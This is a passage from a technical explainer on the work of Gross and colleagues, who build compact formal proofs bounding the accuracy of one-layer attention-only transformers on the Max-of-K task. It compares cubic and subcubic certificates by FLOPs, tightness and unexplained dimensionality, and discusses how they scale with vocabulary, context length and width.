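The total is 331, which accounts for every such list, because there are 11³ − 10³ = 331 ways to fill three positions with numbers from 0 to 10 so that at least one is a 10. Any other last token below 10 gives the same total. If the last token is a 10, all three other positions can be free and the total is 1 + 30 + 300 + 1,000 = 1,331, or 11³. Adding the totals for all eleven last tokens gives 10 × 331 + 1,331 = 4,641. There are 11⁴ − 10⁴ = 4,641 lists with a maximum of 10, so C has counted each of them once.

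Now suppose that the filler 9 fails when c is 2 and passes otherwise. Only nine fillers remain for the last row, which shrinks from 300 lists to 3 × 81 = 243, and the total falls from 331 to 274. Of the 57 lists that C no longer counts, three contain two 9s, and the other 54 have one 9 and one smaller number, such as 9, 2, 10, 5. The network may well answer all 54 correctly. But the lead of the wrong answer in such a list lies between its leads in the two adjacent pure lists, and the one with two 9s has failed, so C can't determine whether the lead in the mixed list is above or below zero. The network may even answer all three lists with two 9s correctly, since the bounds used in the test are pessimistic.

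Testing the fillers one at a time reduces this loss. If C had checked only the worst filler in each group and counted either the whole group or none of it, the single failure of the 9 would have excluded all 300 lists with c = 2 from the count.

### Where v³·k² comes from

The number of cases follows from the choices that define them. There are at most v values for the maximum, v for the last token, v for the filler and k for the number of copies, which makes O(v³·k) cases. For four numbers from 0 to 63 the exact count is 178,816. Trying two orders for each doubles the work but doesn't affect how it grows. Each case needs a softmax over k scores and a weighted sum of k numbers, and both take O(k) steps. Multiplying these gives

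O(v³·k) × O(k) = O(v³·k²).

This works only if everything else in a case takes no more than O(k) steps. C multiplies out the five tables only once, in O(v²·d) steps, which is fewer than v³ when d is smaller than v. It also sorts the positions by β only once for each last token.

The wrong answers are a bigger obstacle because there are v−1 of them, and checking the lead of each one in every case would take at least v⁴ steps in total. Gross and colleagues avoid this by caching, which means storing a result once and looking it up afterwards. For each maximum m and token t, C stores the largest value of g(t) combined with the worst r, over all wrong answers. For each m and last token, it stores the largest value of s. Filling these two caches takes O(v³) steps, up to smaller terms, and C can then check each case without going through the wrong answers individually. The arguments about pure lists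 and token order still apply because they hold for any values of g.

Storing the maxima separately has a price in tightness, because different terms can now refer to different wrong answers. Consider the list 49, 49, 50, 12, and use the average attention step from the trained networks. The 50 gets 63% of the attention and the two 49s get 37%. For the wrong answer 49, attending to the 50 counts for about −21.7 and attending to a 49 for about +21.7, so the lead is

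0.63 × (−21.7) + 0.37 × 21.7 ≈ −5.7

and the network is right. But suppose that in the row for 50 some other answer trails by only 7. The cached value for the 50 is then −7, and C computes

0.63 × (−7) + 0.37 × 21.7 ≈ +3.5.

The test fails, although neither 49 nor the other answer comes close to winning.

C does not use this shortcut when c is 0. Such a list has no filler to loop over, so there are only about v² cases, few enough for C to check every wrong answer in full.

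### The result for lists of four

The certificate's lower bound on accuracy averages 0.9531 across the 151 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.0087. The true accuracy averages 0.9992, so the tightness is about 0.954. On average, C fails to certify roughly 787,000 lists, but the networks get only about 13,400 wrong, so they answer nearly all of the uncertified lists correctly.

Failures on near-ties could produce a figure like this. If C rejected the filler m−1 whenever the maximum appears only once in the list, and accepted every other filler, the counting rule could not count roughly 756,000 lists as correct, and the bound would be about 0.955. The real failures surely differ from network to network, but near-ties are the natural place to expect them, because softmax separates 50 from 49 by a factor of only 3.4, and 50 from 46 by a factor of about 140.

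Gross and colleagues estimate that the computation takes 2²⁵ FLOPs, or about 34 million. With v = 64 and k = 4, v³k² equals 2²², so the hidden constant factor is about 8. They estimate that brute force would take 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, about four million times as many. Running the network on individual lists with only 2²⁵ FLOPs would certify about four of them.

The factor of four million overstates the cubic proof's advantage, because the brute-force program was far from efficient. A program that looked up each list in the five tables would need about 500 operations per list, or roughly 2³³ in total. At k = 4, the cubic certificate needs only about 250 times fewer operations than that program, which would return the exact accuracy. The advantage grows quickly with the length of the list, because each additional token multiplies the number of lists by 64 and barely changes k².

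### How little the certificate needs to know

The cubic proof uses little of what Gross and colleagues had found out about the networks. It splits the computation into the QK route, the OV route and the direct path, but still works by brute force within each, reading every entry of the tables and relying on no pattern in them. Brute force on the whole network treats it as an arbitrary function that assigns 64 logits to each list, or about a billion numbers in all, whereas the five tables hold 12,800. Most of the compression comes from the split, which the architecture of any one-layer attention-only transformer allows, regardless of what the network has learned.

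According to Gross and colleagues, the proof takes from their interpretation at most the idea that the network attends to the largest number and "everything else is noise". That idea suggested grouping lists by their maximum and taking the worst case over order. The certificate does not use the fact that attention rises steadily from small numbers to large ones, or that this rise is nearly the same whatever the last token is. It would work equally well if the attention scores of the smaller numbers were random, provided that the maximum still scored far enough above them. Gross and colleagues expect the convexity theorems to apply to other tasks in which a network must retrieve one element of a list.

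## Certificates cheaper than the cube of the vocabulary

Two parts of the cubic certificate's computation take v³ steps. C tests every combination of largest number, last token and filler, and when it fills its caches, it compares all the wrong answers for every pair of tokens. Gross and colleagues found ways to avoid both, and the resulting certificates take only 2²¹ to 2²² FLOPs for lists of four, about a sixteenth to an eighth as many as the cubic one.

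These certificates save computation by merging cases that the cubic certificate kept separate and assuming the worst of each merged group. This loosens the bound only slightly when the merged cases are nearly alike. The bounds are sound for any weights, but they are useful only when the network's weights have the right patterns, such as attention that rises steadily with the size of a number. For the trained networks, the average bounds range from practically zero to 0.70.

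### Testing all the small fillers together

A trained network gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. A filler far below the maximum gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters. Gross and colleagues therefore choose a whole number G, the gap, and test all fillers at least G below the maximum m together. Each test covers one choice of m, last token q and number of fillers, so C runs about v²k tests instead of v³k.

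The test has to hold for the worst of these fillers, but trying each of them with each m and q would take C too many steps. Instead, C separately looks up the most attention that any allowed filler draws and the most harm that any allowed filler does when attended to. Running maxima make this fast. For a given last token, the highest attention score among tokens 0 to t is the larger of the highest score among tokens 0 to t−1 and the score of t, so each entry takes one comparison and the whole table takes v² steps.

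The two maxima can belong to different tokens. In the earlier invented example with a maximum of 50, the filler 49 had an attention factor of 3 and an effect of +10 in favour of the wrong answer, while the filler 48 had a factor of 1 and an effect of +20. C now combines the 3 with the 20. For two fillers, it computes a lead of

(12 × (−20) + 2 × 3 × 20) / (12 + 2 × 3) = −6.7

although the worst real list has a lead of −10.0.

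C also simplifies the last position by treating it as holding another filler unless q is the maximum, though it still uses q to look up the attention scores. The list then contains only two kinds of token, so the worst order is easy to find. It puts the more harmful kind in the positions that attract the most attention.

Lists that contain a number less than G below the maximum, other than the maximum itself, get no test and count as wrong. With a maximum of 10 and a gap of 3, these are the lists that contain an 8 or a 9. C can certify at most 2,465 of the 4,641 lists with this maximum. The loss is smaller for larger numbers, and with a maximum of 50 the same gap leaves 89% of the lists. If every test used the same gap and passed, the certified share of all lists of four would be about

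((65 − G) / 64)⁴

which is 94% for a gap of 2, 77% for a gap of 5 and 55% for a gap of 10.

In practice the gap can differ for each combination of m, q and number of fillers. The proof only needs to contain the table of about v²k gaps and the check that each one passes. The FLOP count doesn't include the search for gaps that work. The most straightforward search takes longer than brute force, although Gross and colleagues think it would be very easy to speed up.

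In the network Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the gaps are typically between 1 and 5, and relying on them excludes about 6.9% of the lists. With no other losses, a certificate could therefore reach a bound of about 0.93. The actual bounds are much lower because the other shortcuts make the tests harder to pass, and C needs wider gaps to compensate. Gross and colleagues also sketch extra tables that might recover some of the excluded lists, but did not implement them.

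### Bounding each route by its spread

The gap reduces the number of tests, but C must also avoid comparing every wrong answer for every pair of tokens. The effect of a filler t is EVOU[t, j] − EVOU[t, m], which depends on three tokens. C replaces this with the spread of row t, which is its largest entry minus its smallest. Computing all the spreads takes one pass through the table, or v² steps.

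This in effect assumes that the right answer always has the lowest entry in the row. In the closely studied network, a diagonal entry exceeds the other entries by 21.7 on average, and the spread of a row is typically about 43, roughly twice as much.

The direct path contributes EU[q, j] − EU[q, m], which also depends on three tokens, so C likewise replaces it with the spread of row q. C needs no such shortcut for attention to the maximum itself, because the lead of j over m in row m of EVOU depends on only two tokens. C can therefore find the strongest wrong answer in each row exactly.

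The same network shows how these pieces combine. Suppose a list has one copy of the maximum and three fillers exactly G below it. Attending to the maximum typically leaves the strongest wrong answer at least 7 behind, and C assumes that attending to a filler puts a wrong answer 43 ahead. With a factor of 3.4 in attention for each step in size, and without the small positional terms, the highest lead that C has to allow for is:

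| Gap | Lead before adding the direct path |
|---|---|
| 2 | +3.1 |
| 3 | −3.6 |
| 4 | −6.0 |
| 5 | −6.7 |

A wider gap brings the lead closer to −7 but never below it, while the direct path adds the same amount whatever the gap is. If the direct path's spread for this last token is 5, C needs a gap of 4 instead of 3. If the spread is 7 or more, C can't certify any of these lists, however wide the gap. A crude bound on the direct path can therefore make certification fail, even though the path has little effect on the network's actual answers.

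### Mean plus difference

Much of this loss is avoidable, because the direct path affects the answers in nearly the same way whatever the last token is. C can compute this shared effect exactly and apply the crude bound only to the remainder.

Reversing the sign of the lead gives the margin by which the right answer wins, and we want the smallest such margin. Let x be the largest number, y a wrong answer and z the last token. The attention head contributes f(x, y) to the margin, and the direct path contributes h(y, z). (f also depends on z through the attention weights, but we can ignore that for now.) C needs the smallest f(x, y) + h(y, z) over all y, for every pair of x and z. Computing this directly takes v³ steps. Finding the smallest f and the smallest h separately takes only v², but they may come from different wrong answers.

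Gross and colleagues use what they call the "mean+diff trick". Let h̄(y) be the average of h(y, z) over all last tokens. Then

f(x, y) + h(y, z) = [f(x, y) + h̄(y)] + [h(y, z) − h̄(y)].

C minimises each bracket over y separately and adds the results. Each bracket involves only two tokens, so this also takes about v² steps.

Here is a small example with two wrong answers and a single largest number:

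| Wrong answer y | f | h, depending on the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −11 to −9 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 to 1 |

The smallest possible total is −1 for either answer. Minimizing f and h separately gives 0 and −11, so the bound is −11. If h averages −10 for one answer and 0 for the other, then f + h̄ is 0 for both answers, and h is never more than 1 below its average. The rewriting therefore gives a bound of 0 − 1 = −1, which equals the true minimum.

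The certificate needs a separate result for each combination of largest number and last token, so that it can count the combinations that pass even when others fail. If C needed only one overall minimum, it could find it more easily by adding the smallest f and the smallest h for each wrong answer and taking the lowest sum. That method is exact and takes about v² steps.

If h never differs from its average by more than ε, the rewriting gives a bound at most 2ε below the true minimum. When h varies a lot, separate minima can give a better bound. Suppose f is always 0, h is always 0 for answer 2, and h is 0 or 20 equally often for answer 1. Separate minima give the correct value of 0, but the rewriting gives −10, because h can be 10 below its average for answer 1. Both bounds are sound, so C could compute both and keep the better one. The inequality would also hold with any other function of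 y in place of the average, such as one taken from the strongest pattern of the SVD.

In the certificate, Gross and colleagues average over the last tokens when computing both the direct path and the share of attention that goes to the maximum. This raises the average bound from 0.349 to 0.702 without changing the rounded FLOP count. If all lists used the same gap, a bound of 0.349 would correspond to a gap of about 16, and 0.702 to a gap of about 6. The improvement is consistent with their finding that replacing every row of EU with the average row barely changes the bound.

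### Low-rank tables

Multiplying out each of the three large tables, EQKE, EVOU and EU, takes about v²d steps. This is easiest to avoid for EQKE, because it is very close to rank one. C can instead compute a rank-one approximation from the factors in about vd² steps, but must then bound the approximation error.

The √2 rule is the simplest way to do that. The second singular value of EQKE averages about 13, so entries of the remainder in the same row differ by at most about 18.5, or 3.3 after division by √d. On the same scale, increasing a number by one adds about 1.24, so C has to treat each filler as if it were two or three numbers closer to the maximum than it is.

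The error also stays small if C first removes the strongest patterns from each of the four matrices whose product is EQKE. Gross and colleagues remove two patterns from each embedding matrix and one each from Wq and Wk. This splits each embedding matrix into three pieces and each of the other two matrices into two, so the product expands into 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 terms. All but one contain a rank-one piece and are easy to compute exactly. The remaining term is a product of four matrices whose entries look like random noise. In the closely studied network, entries in the same row of that product differ by at most 1.85, but C can't use this figure without computing the whole product. The √2 rule gives a limit of 10.7.

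### The row-difference bound

A better limit comes from the spreads of the rows. Suppose we want to know how much two entries in the same row of a product AB can differ. For row r and columns i and j, the difference is

A[r, 1] × (B[1, i] − B[1, j]) + A[r, 2] × (B[2, i] − B[2, j]) + …

No bracket is larger in absolute value than the spread of the corresponding row of B. The difference is therefore at most

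|A[r, 1]| × (spread of row 1 of B) + |A[r, 2]| × (spread of row 2 of B) + …

If A = (1, −1) and B has the rows (3, 1) and (2, 1), then AB = (1, 0), so its two entries differ by 1. The rows of B have spreads of 2 and 1, so the bound on this difference is 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. The bound is too high because it uses the absolute values of A's entries and so ignores the minus sign. Both rows of B have their larger entry in the first column, so the minus sign makes their spreads partly cancel.

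In return, C computes the spreads of B only once and reuses them for every row of A. For the direct path, A is the 64 × 32 matrix E_last and B is the 32 × 64 matrix U. Computing AB takes v²d = 131,072 multiplications, while the row-difference bound requires only reading the 4,096 entries of the two matrices.

The bound applies to a product of two matrices, so for the noise term in EQKE, C first has to multiply some of the four factors together. It can try different ways of splitting the product in two and keep the lowest bound. In the closely studied network, Gross and colleagues obtained a bound of about 5.7 this way, roughly half of what the √2 rule gives. Dividing by √d reduces it to about 1 point of attention score, which is less than the change in score when a number increases by one.

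C can apply the bound to each of the four factors in turn instead of multiplying them. This takes only O(vd) steps, but the overestimate grows at each factor, which makes the bound on accuracy much weaker.

The row-difference bound also combines well with mean plus difference. If the rows of A share a large component, C can multiply their average by B exactly and apply the row-difference bound only to the deviations. How much this helps depends on the network's weights. If averaging improves the bound on the direct path, for example, the embeddings of different tokens have a strong common component that U does not filter out well.

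### One hundred ways to combine the shortcuts

A certificate has to handle the attention error, the direct path and the final combination of the routes, and the method for each can be chosen independently.

| Part | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Attention error | Two that multiply out the full table (v²d steps), five that use the √2 rule or the row-difference bound on partly multiplied factors (vd² steps), three that apply the row-difference bound to all factors in turn (vd steps) | 10 |
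| Direct path | Two that multiply out the table (v²d steps), three that use the row-difference bound with or without a common part taken out first (vd steps) | 5 |
| Combining the routes | With or without mean plus difference | 2 |

This gives 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 certificates, or 102 with brute force and the cubic certificate. Some of the options are included only for comparison. For example, one of the two that multiply out EU uses the largest spread of any row, whatever the last token is, which never gives a tighter bound than using each row's own spread. Gross and colleagues ran the strategies on all 151 networks.

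### Results for lists of four

The table gives bounds averaged over the 151 networks and FLOP counts rounded to the nearest power of 2. The last column uses the formula above to convert each bound into a gap, which is roughly how far below the maximum the other numbers would have to be if the gap were the same for all lists.

| Certificate | Bound on accuracy | FLOPs | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
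| Cubic, for comparison | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | – |
| Full tables, with mean plus difference | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 6 |
| Full tables, without mean plus difference | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 16 |
| Low-rank QK | 0.675 | 2²² | 7 |
| Low-rank QK, singular-value bounds only | 0.284 | 2²² | 18 |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 8 |
| Low-rank direct path, singular-value bounds only | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | – |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 | 2²¹ | 8 |
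| Quadratic QK | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 17 |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 | 2²¹ | 18 |

Replacing EQKE with its strongest patterns lowers the bound only slightly, from 0.702 to 0.675, provided C bounds the remainder well. So those few patterns contain nearly all of what matters about the networks' attention. Doing the same to the direct path lowers the bound more, and doing both lowers it to 0.610.

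The √2 rule probably explains only part of the fall to 0.284 with singular-value bounds. Gross and colleagues fitted a line to the tightness of certificates that use this rule for the attention error. For a typical network, whose top singular value is 620 times the next, the line gives about 0.56. The version in the table most likely also leaves out mean plus difference.

For the direct path, singular-value bounds alone give a vacuous result. A bound of 0.0000034 corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. There are 57 lists made of four identical numbers from 7 to 63, the range in which the networks typically copy correctly, so C probably certified only those. Such lists have no fillers, and C can check them exactly within its compute limit. For all the others, the error limit on the direct path was presumably larger than the lead of the right answer. A wider gap can't make up for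 that, as the example with a spread of 7 showed, although a wide enough gap does outweigh an attention error.

The two quadratic certificates apply the row-difference bound to all four factors of the attention error. They certify fewer than half as many lists as the corresponding low-rank versions (0.316 compared with 0.675, and 0.283 compared with 0.610).

None of the low-rank certificates needs noticeably fewer FLOPs than the one with full tables, and low-rank QK needs about twice as many. Low rank can't save much at this size because d is half of v, which makes vd² half of v²d, and checking the SVD adds some computation. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, the best certificate that needs less computation than the cubic one is therefore the one that multiplies out all the tables and uses mean plus difference.

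### Why the OV route stayed expensive

Gross and colleagues could not find a way to bound EVOU without multiplying it out. The row-difference bound limits how far apart the entries of a row can be, which is useful for showing that a part of the network has little effect. For EVOU, C must instead show that one particular entry in each row is much larger than the other 63, and a limit on the spread doesn't determine which entry is largest.

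Low-rank approximation doesn't help either, because EVOU, unlike the other two large tables, is not close to rank one. In a rank-one matrix, every row is a multiple of the same row, so the largest entry can be in only two columns, one for positive multiples and one for negative. A network that copies needs the largest entry to be in a different column for each token. A rank-two matrix can do this in principle, if the tokens correspond to different angles on a circle, but with 64 evenly spaced angles the correct entry exceeds its neighbours by only about 0.2% of the row's spread. In the closely studied network, the lead is typically at least 7 out of a spread of about 43, or 16%, so its copying probably relies on a rank higher than two.

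Since d is 32, EVOU can contain at most 32 patterns, yet the networks use it to copy nearly all of the 64 tokens. Gross and colleagues attribute their difficulty partly to not understanding how the weights do this. They suggest that a faster check would need a more sophisticated algorithm based on convex hulls, which are the smallest convex shapes containing a set of points. The points here could be the columns of U, which are 32-dimensional vectors, one for each possible answer. Copying works if the vector the head picks up from a token points further towards that token's column than towards any other. Comparing each vector with each column takes v²d steps, and a faster method would have to exploit how the columns are arranged.

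The low-rank methods for QK and the direct path can replace at most two of the three large multiplications, so they can reduce the number of steps by a constant factor but can't change how it grows. Until someone finds a way to replace the third, every certificate listed below the cubic one in the table takes O(v²k² + v²d) steps, including the two called quadratic.

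## How the cost grows with vocabulary, context length and width

For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, the cubic certificate takes about 2²⁵ FLOPs and the faster ones take 2²¹ to 2²². A modern computer can do either in a fraction of a second, so the difference hardly matters at this size. It starts to matter with longer lists and larger vocabularies, and the FLOP formulas predict how large it becomes. Gross and colleagues tested the same certificates on another 604 networks, 151 for each of four larger settings.

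### Where each term comes from

Each term in the formulas is either the number of cases times the work per case, or the work required for a matrix operation.

| Term | Operation behind it | Certificates | Value for v = 64, k = 4, d = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| vᵏ⁺¹kd | Running the network (kvd steps) on each of vᵏ lists | Brute force | 137 billion |
| v³k² | A softmax over k scores for each of about v³k pure lists | Cubic | 4.2 million |
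| v²k² | A softmax over k scores for each of about v²k merged tests | All those below cubic | 65,536 |
| v²d | Multiplying out a v × v table | All those below cubic | 131,072 |
| vd² | Multiplying a v × d matrix by a d × d matrix, or checking an SVD | Low-rank QK | 65,536 |
| vd | Reading every entry of a v × d matrix once | Low-rank direct path and the quadratic versions | 2,048 |

The cubic certificate's formula omits the v²d term for its tables because v³ is always larger. The formulas for the subcubic certificates all include a v²d term for the OV table, so reducing the work on the other tables to vd² or vd barely changes the total.

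### Why context length moves out of the exponent

The work for brute force grows exponentially with k because each new position multiplies the number of lists by v. For the cubic certificate, a longer list only allows more copies of the filler. With v = 64, each additional position adds 87,360 cases. At k = 20 there are 1,576,576 cases, about nine times as many as at k = 4. These cases cover all 64²⁰ lists, or about 10³⁶.

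C counts all those lists without going through them, using a rule that includes the power nᶜ. Computing this power takes a few multiplications, even when the result has more than 30 digits. The number of steps therefore no longer grows exponentially, although the value of nᶜ still does.

The factor of k from the softmax looks avoidable. In the worst order, all the fillers are at one end of the line of positions, so C could store running totals of the positional factors exp(β) for each last token and look up how much attention the fillers get. This would reduce v³k² to v³k and v²k² to v²k without loosening the bound.

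### Results for longer lists and a larger vocabulary

The next table gives averages over 151 networks in each setting, with FLOPs rounded to the nearest power of 2. "Subcubic" refers to the certificate with full tables and mean plus difference, which was the best subcubic certificate at k = 4.

| k | v | Network's accuracy | Brute-force FLOPs | Cubic bound | Cubic FLOPs | Subcubic bound | Subcubic FLOPs |
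|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 0.702 | 2²¹ |
| 5 | 64 | 0.9990 | 2⁵⁴ | 0.941 | 2²⁶ | 0.705 | 2²² |
| 10 | 64 | 0.9988 | 2⁸⁶ | 0.914 | 2²⁸ | 0.674 | 2²³ |
| 20 | 64 | 0.995 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 0.884 | 2²⁹ | 0.561 | 2²⁴ |
| 10 | 128 | 0.9972 | 2⁹⁶ | 0.882 | 2³¹ | 0.622 | 2²⁴ |

Gross and colleagues ran brute force only for k = 4. For the other four settings they estimated the accuracy by importance sampling, which draws some kinds of input more often than they occur and then corrects for this. Those estimates could be slightly wrong, and so could any tightness calculated from them, such as 0.89 for the cubic certificate at k = 20, but the bounds don't depend on the sampling.

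The brute-force FLOP counts for longer lists are estimates, because nobody could run the computation. For k = 20, Gross and colleagues estimate that it would take about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Their brute-force program was wasteful, but a program that looked up every list in the five tables would still need about 2,560 operations per list at k = 20, or 2¹³¹ in total, which is also infeasible. The cubic certificate took less than two minutes for each of the three longer lists at v = 64.

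The measured FLOPs follow the formulas fairly well. When k goes from 4 to 20, k² grows by a factor of 25, and the cubic certificate's FLOPs grow by a factor of 16 after rounding. Doubling the vocabulary should multiply them by 8, and it does. For the subcubic certificate, v²k² + v²d grows by a factor of 9 between k = 4 and k = 20, and the measured FLOPs grow by a factor of 8. Doubling the vocabulary should quadruple this certificate's FLOPs but only about doubles them, although rounding may hide part of the increase.

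The cubic certificate's computation time scales as v³k² and the subcubic certificate's as v²k², so the subcubic certificate saves a factor of v, the vocabulary size. That factor is 16 at k = 4 and 32 at k = 20, and in both cases the loss in tightness is far larger than the saving in time. At v = 128 the saving is a factor of 128. Whether giving up the cubic certificate is worthwhile therefore depends on the vocabulary size.

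### Why the bounds fall

A longer list is more likely to contain a number just below its maximum, and those are the lists that the certificates find hardest. With v = 64, the share of lists that contain a number exactly one below the maximum is about

1 − (63/64)ᵏ

which is 6% for k = 4, 15% for k = 10 and 27% for k = 20. Over the same range, the share of lists that the cubic certificate leaves uncertified rises more slowly, from 5% to 9% and then 12%. At k = 20 it must therefore certify more than half of these near-ties.

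The networks trained on longer lists probably separate neighbouring numbers more sharply, as they have to pick out one number among 20. The subcubic results point the same way. For lists of length k, the formula that converts a bound into an equivalent gap becomes

((65 − G) / 64)ᵏ.

A gap of 6, which roughly matches the bound at k = 4, would certify only 20% of the lists at k = 20. The actual bound of 0.561 corresponds to a gap of about 3. So each test became easier to pass, but not by enough to make up for the larger number of close cases.

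Some of the weaker certificates even improve as lists get longer:

| Certificate | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 10, v = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tables, with mean plus difference | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.674 | 0.561 | 0.622 |
| Full tables, without mean plus difference | 0.349 | 0.405 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.390 |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 0.610 | 0.628 | 0.625 | 0.526 | 0.595 |
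| Quadratic QK and direct path | 0.283 | 0.335 | 0.390 | 0.321 | 0.384 |

Mean plus difference adds 0.35 to the bound at k = 4 but only 0.075 at k = 20. This is also consistent with sharper attention, because a crude estimate of the direct path weakens the bound less when the right answer has a larger lead to begin with. Singular-value bounds on the direct path alone remain almost useless in all five settings.

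The larger vocabulary needs a different explanation. Both bounds are lower with 128 numbers, even though only 7.5% of the lists of ten contain a number one below the maximum, half the share with 64. The subcubic certificate's equivalent gap rises from about 3.5 to about 7. We would expect this if the networks spread roughly the same range of attention scores over twice as many numbers, making each step half as large. Gross and colleagues don't report the attention steps for these networks, so this is a guess.

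### Which variable dominates

Doubling the vocabulary size v multiplies the compute needed for the cubic certificate by 8, and doubling the context length k multiplies it by 4. The width doesn't affect this scaling as long as it is smaller than the vocabulary size.

The compute for certificates below cubic is v² × (k² + d), where the d term comes from multiplying out the tables. With d = 32, that term is larger than k² only for lists up to k = 5. At k = 20, k² is 400 and the tables account for only about 7% of the formula, so even a perfect replacement for the OV table would save very little. This is why all the certificates below cubic take the same 2²⁴ FLOPs at that length.

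Language models are much further along in the same direction. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of v = 50,257, a context length of k = 1,024 and a width of d = 768. Putting these sizes into the formulas gives:

| Term | Value at GPT-2 small's sizes |
|---|---|
| v³k² | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| v²k² | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| v²d | 1.9 × 10¹² |
| vd² | 3.0 × 10¹⁰ |

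For brute force, the formula gives a number with more than 4,800 digits.

This is only arithmetic, and no such certificate exists for GPT-2 small, because the formulas apply to a network with a single attention layer and GPT-2 small has twelve, each followed by a nonlinear layer. The proofs also depend on the right answer being the largest number in the list, and predicting the next word has no comparable rule.

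The amount of computation isn't the obstacle. Even with the constant factor of about 8 from the small networks, v³k² is less than 1% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The term for multiplying out the tables, which took so much effort to avoid in the small networks, is more than a thousand times smaller than v²k². At this size, reducing the number of tests or the softmax computation would help most. Running totals, for example, would reduce v²k² to v²k, or 2.6 × 10¹².

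### What the formulas leave out

None of the formulas contains the number of layers. In a one-layer network, the vector at each position depends only on the position and the token there, so a table with v rows covers every case. After one attention layer, the same vector can depend on all the earlier tokens. An exact table for the second layer would need a row for every possible beginning of the text, so its size would again grow exponentially with context length.

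C can avoid such a table by bounding the first layer's output, but the errors then grow from layer to layer. In their conference slides, Gross and colleagues list an open problem: how to suppress exponential growth with the number of layers. They suggest starting with induction heads, a simple mechanism that continues repeated sequences and normally takes two layers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a related problem in an older verification method, which tracks the possible values inside a network as a geometric shape. The shape's description gets longer with every layer, making the method impractical for a network the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. That work concerns small changes to a single input, where there is no average to bound, so depth is a problem even for a much narrower guarantee.

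The formulas also apply only if the weight matrices on each route can be multiplied together in advance, which a nonlinear layer prevents. The most common kind replaces negative values with zero, so its output for the sum of two vectors generally differs from the sum of its outputs for each. C therefore cannot look up each token's contribution separately and add the results. It needs a new method for the layer, which adds its own term to the formulas.

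Human work is probably the largest omission from these compute estimates. For Max-of-K, Gross and colleagues could reuse their work across many networks. Their theorems hold for any vocabulary size and list length, so they needed no new mathematics to go from lists of 4 numbers to lists of 20, and the same arguments cover all 755 networks.

A new task or architecture requires new theorems. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies the need to write a proof by hand for each model and task as the main obstacle to larger cases. The 755 networks show that models sharing both an architecture and a task do not each need a new handwritten proof, but the obstacle remains for all other models. In their slides, Gross and colleagues propose automating both the interpretation of networks and the writing of proofs, but they do not yet have a method that connects the two.

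## Why cheaper certificates give weaker guarantees

Gross and colleagues ran all 102 strategies on the 151 networks trained on lists of four, producing 15,402 certificates. These let them see how much tightness is lost with each reduction in computation and whether knowing more about a network reduces that loss.

### The frontier between FLOPs and tightness

Gross and colleagues plotted each certificate's FLOPs against its tightness. A certificate is on the frontier if no other gives a tighter bound with the same or fewer FLOPs. Going by the averages, the frontier has three main points: brute force at 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, the cubic certificate at 2²⁵, and the certificate with full tables and mean plus difference at 2²¹. Rounding hides some smaller steps. For example, with lists of five, a low-rank direct path lowers the rounded FLOPs from 2²² to 2²¹ and the bound from 0.705 to 0.649.

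The bound falls much faster at the low-compute end of the frontier. Going from brute force to the cubic certificate halves the FLOPs 22 times and lowers the bound by 4.6 percentage points, or 0.2 points per halving. The next four halvings lower it by another 25 points, or about 6 points each. Part of this contrast arises because the brute-force program does unnecessary computation. If we started from the more efficient one, which would take about 2³³ FLOPs, each early halving would lower the bound by 0.6 points, still only a tenth as much as each later one.

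The first reductions in computation weaken the guarantee little because they mostly remove repetition. Brute force recomputes the same contributions for different lists, while the cubic certificate computes each table entry once and keeps its exact value. To run in less than cubic time, C has to treat different tokens as if they were the same or replace exact values with bounds.

Most strategies are well below the frontier, so the amount of computation alone doesn't determine how good a guarantee is.

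### Counting what a certificate leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues compare strategies by how much understanding each one uses, which they measure by counting what it leaves unexplained. A certificate's unexplained dimensionality is the number of free parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour completely, assuming the network really has the structure the certificate relies on.

Each certificate treats some parts of the network as white boxes, using their known structure, and others as black boxes, where C has to go through all the values. A black box counts as an arbitrary function, so one that assigns two numbers to each of 64 tokens has 64 × 2 = 128 dimensions. The certificate's total is the sum of the dimensions of all its black boxes.

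Brute force treats the whole network as a single black box that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ lists, which gives 64⁵ = 2³⁰ dimensions. The cubic certificate instead treats each of the five tables as a black box, for a total of 12,800 dimensions, or about 2¹⁴. Relying on a pattern reduces the count further. For example, a 64 × 64 table of rank one counts as 128 dimensions instead of 4,096.

| Certificate | Unexplained dimensions | FLOPs | Bound |
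|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2³⁰ | 2⁴⁷ | 0.999 |
| Cubic | 2¹⁴ | 2²⁵ | 0.953 |
| Full tables, with mean plus difference | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Low-rank QK | 2¹² | 2²² | 0.675 |
| Low-rank direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 0.633 |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 0.610 |
| Quadratic QK | 2¹² | 2²¹ | 0.316 |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | 2¹³ | 2²¹ | 0.283 |

Gross and colleagues find a "suggestive correlation" between shorter proofs and fewer unexplained dimensions. In these averages, the correlation comes almost entirely from the differences between brute force, the cubic certificate and everything else. Among the subcubic certificates, low-rank QK leaves half as many dimensions unexplained as full tables, but takes twice the FLOPs. Making the direct path low-rank as well doubles the number of unexplained dimensions, even though the certificate uses more of the interpretation.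 Rounding may exaggerate these differences. But at this size, splitting the direct path into its factors could hardly have reduced the count, because E_last and U together have 4,096 entries, as many as the table they replace.

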